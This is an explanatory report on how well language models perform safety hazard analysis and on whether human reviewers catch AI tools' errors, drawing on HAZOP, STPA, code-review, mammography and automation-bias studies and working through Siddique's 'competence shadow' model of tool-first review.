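A German project compared a structured AI tool with an off-the-shelf model and with human experts. Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* explains the procedure. An engineer briefly describes the system, the tool turns the description into requirements, and the engineer corrects these before the tool suggests hazards. The engineer then deletes duplicates and irrelevant items, and the tool proposes ratings. A short abstract with the same title, *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, reports the results for a factory where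 people and robots share a workspace. The tool produced better hazards than the off-the-shelf model and took less of the experts' time than traditional workshops, but it found fewer hazards than experts working without it. The abstract doesn't say how many fewer.

Some hazards come from a combination of conditions that are harmless separately, and a form may not help if the model doesn't recognise the combination. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, sensor readings from 60 scenarios. The models almost always noticed a single reading above its limit. When several readings were high but still below their limits, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning, and putting the readings in a table made no consistent difference. Iqbal decided which combinations deserved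 a warning, and an engineer might disagree about some of them. But a HAZOP team would want to discuss a tank whose temperature and pressure both rose towards their limits.

### HAZOP worksheets for chemical plants

The clearest figures on error rates in AI tools' output come from process safety. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave the same piping diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model, then compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored over 86% for similarity, but only 19 to 37% of their accident scenarios were valid.

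One likely reason for the gap is that a scenario can be worded much like a correct one and still be wrong. "The valve closes and pressure in the tank rises" differs by one word from "the valve closes and pressure in the tank falls". A program that compares texts would give both a high score, but which one is true depends on whether the valve is at the inlet or the outlet.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. At the rates Lee and colleagues found across the four models, between 7 and 13 of those would be valid. The models mostly suggested procedures as safeguards, like telling an operator to check something. Process engineers generally prefer equipment that works without anyone having to remember it, such as a relief valve.

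The worksheets cost about one US cent each with the Llama model. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report that their tool writes about 200 rows in 20 minutes. If an engineer needs three minutes to check each row, the review takes ten hours. That may still be quicker than a full workshop, but almost all of the cost of the analysis is then the engineer's review time. Separate research examines how well people do such reviews.

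### What earlier tests of ChatGPT found

The first studies used models that are now obsolete, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current tools perform. The studies are still useful because they looked more closely at the kinds of mistakes the models make.

Diemert and Weber put 78 yes-or-no questions about three versions of a water heater to a January 2023 version of ChatGPT and classified every word of the answers. Sixty-four percent of the answers contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than a car. One incorrect answer was that the valve letting water into the tank has no effect on the temperature of the water flowing out.

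Even so, Diemert and Weber found the wrong explanations helpful, because checking them often led to new ideas. They had also told ChatGPT that there were no dangerous events other than the ones they listed. In trial runs without that sentence, it brought up others, such as water freezing in the tank. The experiment therefore tested how well ChatGPT answers questions about known hazards and kept it from suggesting new ones, which might be what a safety team wants most from it.

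The best result for the tools in this period comes from *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*. The researchers took published STPA results for an emergency brake and for a system that manages electricity demand, and had ChatGPT redo the step of finding unsafe control actions. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe actions but missed some that the experts had listed. When led through the method step by step, it found everything on the experts' list and more, even if nobody questioned its answers. It found the most when experts examined each answer before asking the next question. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT, with careful design, "may outperform human experts".

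That conclusion deserves to be taken seriously because two independent teams of experts validated the results, and the step-by-step version needed very little skill from the user. But the best version included human experts, so its results measure a team using the tool rather than the tool alone. The expert list was also short, with four unsafe actions for the command to apply the brakes. The original analysts wrote it for a publication, probably without trying to list everything, and that publication may have been in ChatGPT's training data.

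The same study found that the choice of prompt involved a trade-off between accuracy and completeness. A prompt written specifically for STPA raised the proportion of correct answers by about nine percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct unsafe actions per command than a general prompt that told ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. The general prompt may well be better for safety, even if its list contains more errors, because an engineer can easily delete a wrong entry.

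Thomas (2024), a researcher at MIT, where STPA originated, got a much worse result in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*. Thomas gave ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asked it for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. It listed broken components, such as a faulty thermal control system, although the method asks for dangerous states of the whole satellite, such as entering an unstable orbit. After 22 prompts and about two hours of corrections, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a beginner needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of STPA and 10 to 20 minutes to do it.

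Thomas chose simple prompts because people had been recommending them. The figures for human learners are typical values, not experimental results. He also counted answers as wrong if they broke the rules of STPA, even when they described a real danger. For example, a thermal control failure can destroy a satellite and would be a good entry in an FMEA. He worried most that the wrong answers would look reasonable to someone without training in STPA.

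In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA and a second analysis of how the parts of a system affect one another. Both models quickly produced plenty of text, but they failed to use systems thinking and didn't build on their earlier answers. Thomas saw roughly the same weakness, which defeats the purpose of STPA.

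### Software faults that people had missed

AI tools have done much better at finding faults in code. In March 2026, Anthropic and Mozilla reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Firefox is one of the most carefully checked programs in the world, and people had been looking for this kind of fault in it for over twenty years.

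In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims, but the programs' maintainers confirmed and fixed the flaws.

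A discovery shows that a tool can find a fault, but measuring its detection rate requires planting faults and counting how many it finds. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in a competition for AI systems that combined language models with conventional analysis tools. In the final in August 2025, the seven teams together found 86% of the planted vulnerabilities, up from 37% in the semi-final a year earlier. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted.

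This is relevant to safety engineering because cars and medical devices run on code, and a memory error could stop a brake controller from working. If a cheap tool finds faults that good programmers have overlooked for decades, a company that refuses to use it is probably leaving dangerous errors in its products.

However, AI tools can test their guesses in security work in a way they can't in hazard analysis. If a model flags a possible memory error, it can write an input that should trigger the error, run the program and check whether it crashes. This filters out wrong guesses before a person has to review them. No such test exists for the claim that drivers will be able to cope with sudden braking. Code can also do exactly what the programmer meant and still be unsafe. Other errors never make the program crash, like the lost setting in the radar software of Paccar's trucks.

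Wrong guesses from AI tools can be a nuisance when people submit them without checking. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 because so many people were sending in false ones written by AI. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports from 2025 described real vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6 was examining Firefox around the same time, so the difference in results probably has more to do with how people used the tools than with how good the models were.

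### A trial in which AI replaced a second reader

The best evidence that AI can take over checking work from skilled people comes from medicine. In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI tool scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low and intermediate scores, two read those with the highest, and the tool marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

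*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. They include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings and which the previous screening may have missed.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

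Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers in the group, for example 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got an all-clear. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse.

The gain in sensitivity is a little less impressive than it looks, because the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra finds may be cancers caught early, which is the purpose of screening, but others might never have caused harm. Even if the extra finds are discounted, the hospitals removed nearly half of the expert readings without missing more cancers. This is evidence against the claim that cutting expert checks always makes detection worse.

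MASAI doesn't show that a chatbot can replace a safety engineer. The trial used a specialised, non-generative tool trained to find one disease in one type of image. Researchers had tested the tool before the trial and then compared it directly with the procedure it was meant to replace. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram. No generative tool for hazard analysis has gone through a comparable trial.

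### Why the scores are hard to read

MASAI's researchers could count missed cancers because most of them show up within two years. A missed hazard might never cause an accident, or might cause one only after ten years, when the product, the team and the tool have all changed. Tests of hazard analysis therefore compare the tool's output with an existing reference, and the results depend heavily on which reference is used.

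| Test | What counted as right | Could it reveal a hazard the tool left out? |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Ratings and texts from engineers' workshops | No, the malfunction was given |
| Tetteh and colleagues | Keywords in the output | No |
| Lee and colleagues | One expert worksheet | Only if the worksheet had it |
| Diemert and Weber | The two researchers' judgement | No, the dangerous events were given |
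| *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* | Published expert analyses | Only if the analyses had it |
| Thomas | Past practitioners' results | Only if those results had it |

An incomplete expert list can make a tool's score too low or too high. If the tool finds a hazard that the experts missed, a simple comparison with their list counts the finding as a mistake. If the tool misses the hazard too, the comparison doesn't count the miss.

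Biologists count fish with a method that can also estimate how many hazards an expert and a tool have both missed. Suppose the expert finds 30 hazards and the tool finds 40, with 20 on both lists. The tool found two thirds of the expert's hazards. If it also found two thirds of the hazards the expert missed, the system has about 40/(2/3) = 60 hazards. Together they found 50, so both missed about 10. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 30 × 40/20.

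The method assumes that the expert and the tool miss hazards independently, but they may well miss the same ones, since language models learn from what experts have written. If there are another 10 hazards that neither would ever think of, the true total is 70 and the tool's detection rate is 57% instead of 67%, but comparing the two lists would not reveal this. Planting faults, as DARPA did, has a similar drawback in hazard analysis, because the organisers can only plant hazards that somebody has already thought of.

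Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how well any tool could score. In Wu and colleagues' data, two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. But they were checking existing analyses, and people who look at the same proposed rating are likely to agree more often than people who each rate a case from scratch. Without a measured agreement rate for engineers working independently, nobody can say how far behind the models are. If that rate were, hypothetically, 60%, a model that matches the reference ASIL in 41.5% of cases would be closer to human performance than it seems.

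Severity and controllability depend on details that a written scenario may leave out, such as how closely a lorry is following. Engineers in a workshop can ask the brake specialist what the car would do, while a model in a benchmark gets only a few fields. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from missing information, and a company that supplied better information might get more accurate ratings.

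Finally, the reference data may be easier than real work. Liang and Sin point out that companies rarely publish their HAZOP studies, so researchers test on whatever data they can get. *Improving System Safety in Aviation* reports that a small Llama model picked out the elements of an STPA from descriptions of aviation projects with an F1 of about 80%. But an AI wrote 99 of the 134 documents in its data. Text written by a model is probably tidier than what engineers write, so the score on real documents could be lower.

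## Do people catch the mistakes of a tool whose work they review?

A company that gives safety work to an AI tool will usually keep someone to approve the output. This protects against the tool's errors only when the reviewer catches them. In studies, students, pilots, doctors and programmers caught some errors and missed others in fairly predictable ways. Nobody seems to have published a controlled experiment on safety engineers, so any conclusion about them is an inference from other fields.

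### How complacency develops

Siddique's account of complacency and bias comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments on both. People become complacent when they have several things to do at once, and more so when the tool is nearly always right.

Suppose an engineer has to approve a tool's hazard tables, answer a supplier's questions and prepare for a design review. They can't give all three their full attention, so they divide it, mostly without thinking about it. They found no errors in the first forty tables, while each question they answer lets the supplier get on with the job, so it is reasonable to spend less time on the tables, up to a point. But the engineer doesn't find out when they have passed that point, because a missed error usually has no consequences for months or years. Each table they skim without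 visible harm makes them trust the tool more and pay even less attention to the next one.

A 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested some of the conditions that affect whether people notice an automatic system's failures. Volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about a third of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 80%. The low detection rate under constant reliability disappeared when monitoring the system was their only task. A company that cuts staff is likely to recreate the conditions in which the volunteers missed most failures, because the remaining reviewers take on their former colleagues' work.

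Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't remove complacency. Knowing more about brakes doesn't give an engineer more attention to divide, and an experienced user has seen the tool be right more often.

The clearest comparison comes from medicine, where Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 46% even among the most experienced.

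People may also not realise that they failed to check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights in 1998 and found that they tended to "remember" cues they expected to see but that weren't there. An engineer may therefore sincerely but wrongly report having verified a hazard table.

### Eighty students and an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, has the fullest figures. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid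 could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed 3% of the six events it didn't flag, and students with it missed 41%, although the gauges showed every event. Students with the aid also followed about two thirds of its wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

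The aid still improved the total score by five points, which would be reason enough to use it in many jobs. But the new mistakes occurred when the aid failed, which is when safety depends on a second check. The aid and the students were no longer independent checks. If the students had watched the gauges as carefully as the other group did, they would have missed only about 3% of the aid's omissions.

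The students followed the aid even though they thought it made mistakes. On average they guessed that it was about 82% reliable, when it was actually 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. The experiment was fairly artificial, and the students had nothing at stake. But their task was also easier than reviewing a hazard list, because an engineer has no gauge that turns red when a hazard is missing.

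### Why rare errors are harder to find

People are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it rarely appears. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later work suggests this happens because people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before deciding that they have found something.

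Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted test mammograms into radiologists' everyday work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they saw the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer, they missed 12%.

Improving an AI tool makes its remaining errors rarer, which may make reviewers less likely to catch them. In a hazard analysis with 1,000 items, a tool that gets 2% wrong makes 20 errors, and a reviewer who catches half of them leaves 10. A worse tool that gets 10% wrong makes 100 errors, but a reviewer alert enough to catch 90% of them also leaves 10. In this example, the better tool saves the company a lot of correction work but doesn't make the product safer. In general, if a tool gets a share e of N items wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, N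 × e × (1 − d) errors remain.

It takes a very large drop in vigilance to produce this result, however. The tool's error rate fell to a fifth, so the share of errors that the reviewer misses had to rise fivefold, from 10% to 50%. The measured prevalence effect is smaller than that. If reviewers missed errors in documents at the rates the 2005 volunteers missed tools in pictures, the results would be:

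| Items with an error | Errors per 1,000 items | Share the reviewer misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

On these figures, cutting the tool's error rate from 10% to 1% reduces the errors that survive review only to about a fifth of their previous number. The better tool still leaves fewer errors, so the prevalence effect by itself is not a reason to prefer a bad tool.

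A better tool could also be more dangerous if its remaining errors are subtler than the ones the developers fixed, or if a manager who sees its good record gives the reviewer less time or removes the review. The calculation ignores errors of omission, since a hazard that the tool left out isn't one of the 1,000 items.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without AI help, four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, close to the 2% error rate in the example. The pathologists were wrong without the AI but right with it in 477 observations. Only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm, in which a pathologist was right without the AI but adopted its error when using it. So about nine in ten of the AI's errors did not lead a pathologist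 from a right diagnosis to a wrong one, although the pathologists may have got some of those cases wrong both times.

This is good evidence that experts can use a very accurate tool without following it blindly. But the pathologists could see the tissue image the AI had analyzed, so they could form their own opinion from the same evidence. A reviewer of a hazard table often has only the table and some design documents.

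### Doctors and language models

Most trials in which professionals review a language model's output come from medicine. Some researchers plant errors in the output so they know what the doctors should have caught.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically. They could look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

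The doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. The effect of a planted error was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest, because half of the recommendations in the flawed group were fine. If the doctors in that group did as well on those as the other group did, they lost about 28 points on the rest. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so not everyone looked at the recommendations.

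The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have been better off without it. A tool that is badly wrong in half of all cases is also unrealistic. Doctors who used one for a month would presumably stop trusting it, but six cases may not be enough to learn how unreliable it is.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology, most of them with at least four years' experience after their specialist training. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer, with links to its sources, and could change their own. The assistant's errors arose naturally, which gives a more realistic picture than planting them would.

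The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the assistant's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, so the tool helped almost five times as often as it did harm. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and the assistant was wrong, the doctors kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. When the assistant was right and the doctors were wrong, the doctors did not adopt its answer 36% of the time. Based on Chanda and colleagues' figures, the assistant alone correctly answered about 87% of the questions in the subset that three doctors rated, more than the doctors did with its help. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI second opinions in medicine, describes several earlier trials in which doctors with a language model did not clearly outperform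 the model alone.

Once a tool is good enough, paying someone to review its answers to multiple-choice questions about a rash may well be a waste of money. The case for dropping the reviewer is weaker in safety engineering, where a single missed hazard can matter more than a hundred correct entries and nobody knows the tool's real accuracy. Still, the trials suggest that a company shouldn't count a human signature as a full extra check.

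### Programmers, consultants and the missing trial of safety engineers

Code review is the closest task to safety review that researchers have tested in this way. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers looked for problems in programs, including bugs the researchers had planted. Some started from scratch and others started from a review written by ChatGPT. Those given the ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it listed and mostly looked at the parts of the code it commented on. They did not find a greater number of serious issues than the developers who started from scratch.

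ChatGPT's list was largely right, so it was reasonable for reviewers to keep most of it. Their narrower search is more worrying, because they are less likely to notice an error in a place the list doesn't mention. Developers who started from scratch varied a lot in which parts of the code they commented on. That variety helps when several people review the same work, because one may look where the others don't.

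Knowing that an AI wrote something doesn't seem to make reviewers careless. In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), researchers took code that people had written before ChatGPT existed, injected faults and labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Reviewers scrutinised the labelled code as closely as the rest and spent more time on it. The fictional tool had no track record to reassure them, so the result fits the attention account of complacency, in which people relax after a tool has worked well for them.

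A 2023 experiment with management consultants shows how hard it is to recognise when a task is beyond a tool's abilities. Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On tasks that suited the model, those with access worked faster and did better work. The researchers also chose a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of the consultants without GPT-4 solved it, 19 percentage points more than those with it. Newer models would probably solve this problem, but they have other limits, and users still have to guess what those are.

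The big difference in this experiment was between a task that suited the model and one that didn't. Siddique therefore goes a bit too far in citing the result as direct evidence that the way people and AI work together determines whether the AI helps. The experiment is better evidence that intelligent professionals can't reliably tell these two kinds of task apart.

Siddique estimates that a safety engineer who starts from an AI draft spends 60 to 70% of the review checking what the tool wrote, which leaves 30 to 40% for finding what it missed. His reason is that checking a list brings visible progress, while a search for missing hazards has no clear end. He also expects engineers to doubt themselves when they think of a hazard the tool didn't list. Both effects are plausible.

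Engineering studies that have people review a tool's work usually do so to test the tool. For example, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) measures how many of a model's unsafe control actions a requirements engineer accepts as valid. This treats the engineer's judgment as correct, so it can't reveal errors the engineer missed. Siddique also mentions a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions written by ChatGPT-4 needed an expert's correction. An engineer who has to correct that many is unlikely to become complacent, so inattention may become a bigger problem as the tools improve.

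Researchers could fairly easily test whether engineers catch an AI tool's errors. They could take a good hazard analysis, delete several known hazards, falsify a few ratings, and count how many of the changes engineers find when they review it as an AI draft. A second group could analyse the same system without a draft. Nobody has yet run such a trial, so claims that engineers will or won't catch a tool's errors remain untested.

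### Which measures help?

In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether telling people to check the aid helps. The 144 students did the same simulated flight task, alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second that they had to. A third learned about the two typical errors people make with such aids and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the first, and it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. No form of training reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent.

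Displaying the word "Verify" next to every instruction didn't help people catch mistakes, and neither did adding a second person. The second person also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, so a colleague with nothing else to do might still help. But second reviewers in a company that is cutting costs will also be busy.

Training about AI in particular has a mixed record. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of it and still followed bad advice, although the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants a short introduction to using GPT-4. On the problem that the model got wrong, about 60% of these consultants found the right answer, compared with 70% of those who had GPT-4 without the introduction. Perhaps the introduction made them more confident in the tool.

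Seeing a tool fail may work better than being warned that it can. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some trainees see a diagnostic aid fail during practice. These trainees later checked its output more thoroughly than the others, but they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

Companies often rely on accountability by having a named engineer sign the document. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka and two colleagues, students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But when Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, regardless of what the researchers had told them. These pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with, in which case a company can't get the same benefit by requiring a signature.

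A more promising approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the tool's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper about language models that audit code, cites earlier research in which such "cognitive forcing" reduced over-reliance. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so companies may have trouble getting staff to keep using them.

People can still adopt an AI's mistakes after committing to their own answer. The dermatology doctors had all written down an answer first, as had the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), who estimated whether the share of tumour cells in tissue images was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI help, these experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, which corrected 29 errors and introduced 38, or about 7% of all assessments. This isn't comparable with the 35% in the dermatology study, which counts only cases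 where the doctor was right and the AI wrong. Under time pressure, the experts gave up correct judgements about as often, but the resulting errors were larger.

Committing to an answer before seeing the tool's at least leaves a record. If an engineer writes down ten hazards before opening the tool's list, and the tool omitted one of them, that hazard is already on paper and someone has to decide to remove it. None of these medical experiments tested that advantage, because each question had a single answer rather than a list that could be missing something.

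Confidence displays have produced one encouraging result. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training reviewed ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a confidence rating and a traffic light for each case. The rating was an average of ratings from three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

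The gain may be smaller in practice. A person had inserted the errors, and three other models could probably spot many of them. But the other models may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and then the traffic light would be green when it should be red. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the case ratings, so it is unclear which of them helped.

Explanations and source links can mislead the reviewers they are meant to help. *AI Consilium* cites research in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the harm. In the dermatology study, when the assistant was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no linked source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. The assistant was right more often when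 its sources seemed to support it, which is why apparent support misled the doctors so effectively when the assistant was wrong.

*Trusting the Tool* cites research suggesting that explanations help when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An engineer can quickly compare a quoted requirement with the standard it came from. But checking whether a hazard list is complete takes about as much work as writing a new one, and a fluent explanation of the hazards on the list doesn't reduce that work.

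## Does it matter whether the engineer or the tool does the analysis first?

An engineer could write a hazard list before seeing the tool's, and the two lists together might be better than either alone. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives an optimistic calculation in which a person who finds 80% of the hazards and a tool that finds 70% together find 94%, provided that they miss hazards independently.

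However, an engineer who has already read the tool's list may not search independently. Siddique's March 2026 preprint models this case with formulas simple enough to check.

### The competence shadow

Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way a tool's list narrows an engineer's search to the kinds of hazard the tool is good at finding. He describes four mechanisms and gives each an illustrative value.

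The first effect is scope framing, in which the tool's list shapes what the engineer counts as a hazard. For a robot that cares for elderly people, a tool might list mechanical failures and collisions but nothing about how a person with dementia would react to the robot. Siddique assumes that an engineer who starts from such a list can still reach 80% of the possible hazards. Siddique makes similar assumptions about attention, confidence and time. Reviewers spend 70% of their effort checking what is on the list, which leaves 30% for finding what isn't. They also lose confidence in hazards that only they have thought of, and keep 70% of them. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes shorten the schedule to 60% of the original hours.

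The way the engineer and the tool divide the work determines how many of these four mechanisms apply. In tool-first review, the engineer starts from the tool's analysis, and all four apply. In independent analysis, the engineers and the tool work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst then merges the results, so only time pressure still applies. In human-first work, the engineer writes an analysis and then asks the tool to find gaps in it. Time pressure can still shorten the engineer's part, and the engineer may reject good suggestions.

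The fourth option confines the tool to paperwork, such as formatting and cross-references to standards. The engineer's detection rate falls only if someone mistakes a judgement for paperwork, for example by letting the tool fill in a severity rating. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of safety issues, and there is a 3% chance of such a mistake, which would make the engineer miss half of the issues they would otherwise find. The engineer would then find 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5), or about 84%, on average.

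### Working through tool-first review

Let H be the share of hazards that an engineer finds alone with the full hours, and T the share that the tool finds. Let s be the product of the first three mechanisms, and c the share of the hours that managers leave in the schedule. Siddique's formula for one reviewer is then:

Q = T + (1 − T) × s × c × H

The reviewer keeps everything the tool got right, which contributes T. An unhurried engineer working alone would find a share H of the remaining hazards, but the shadow and the shorter schedule reduce this share to s × c × H.

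In Siddique's example, the engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and the tool finds 65%. The shadow factor s is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, so the reviewer finds 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 8.6% of the hazards that the tool missed. Together, the tool and the reviewer find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68, or 68% of the hazards.

The reviewer therefore adds only three percentage points to what the tool found alone. Three engineers who all read the tool's list first would do a little better, together finding 73% of the hazards if they missed hazards independently.

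Most of the loss comes from attention. With no shadow and no time pressure, the formula gives 95%. Scope framing lowers that to 89%, attention then lowers it to 72%, lost confidence to 70%, and finally the shorter schedule to 68%. But the model inevitably makes checking look wasteful, because it counts only hazards found and assumes that the reviewer never deletes a correct entry. In a real project, checking also removes false entries and corrects wrong ratings.

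The comparison with the engineer's 85% changes both the hours and the use of the tool, since the engineer working alone has 40 hours and the reviewer has 24. Under the model's assumptions, an engineer working alone for 24 hours would find 0.6 × 0.85 = 51%. If management will cut the hours regardless, the tool raises detection from 51% to 68%. If the engineer keeps all 40 hours, tool-first review finds 70%, 15 percentage points less than the engineer would find without the tool.

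How good does the tool have to be before tool-first review does no harm? Setting Q equal to H and solving for T gives:

T = H × (1 − s × c) / (1 − s × c × H) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.84

Siddique gives the same formula but reports the answer as 0.74. That must be a mistake, because a tool at 0.74 would produce 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.086 = 0.76, well below 0.85. The corrected figure strengthens his warning, because it means the tool has to be almost as good as the engineer.

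### How large is the shadow?

Siddique says that the values he uses have not been measured in safety engineering, but he claims that his qualitative conclusions hold for a wide range of values. Two experiments from other kinds of work allow a rough check.

In Skitka's simulated flight task, students noticed 59% of the events that the aid didn't flag, compared with 97% without the aid. The ratio of these rates, s, was therefore about 0.61.

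The second is the code-review experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from those reviews ended up with a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. They therefore found about 8 of the 58 percentage points that ChatGPT missed, or 14%, compared with the 50% that developers found without its reviews. Dividing 14% by 50% gives an s of about 0.28. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average, and because the issues ChatGPT missed may have been harder for anyone to find.

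Putting these values into Siddique's example, with the full 40 hours, gives the following:

| Where s comes from | s | Hazards found, tool at 65% | Tool needed to match the engineer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddique's assumption | 0.17 | 70% | 83% |
| Code review | 0.28 | 73% | 80% |
| Students watching gauges | 0.61 | 83% | 69% |

In all three rows, an engineer who finds 85% alone does worse after reading the list from a tool that finds 65%, so the direction of the effect holds up fairly well. The size of the effect is less certain, ranging from a loss of 2 points to a loss of 15 under Siddique's assumption, the most pessimistic of the three. The true value could also lie outside this range, because neither task is much like hazard analysis.

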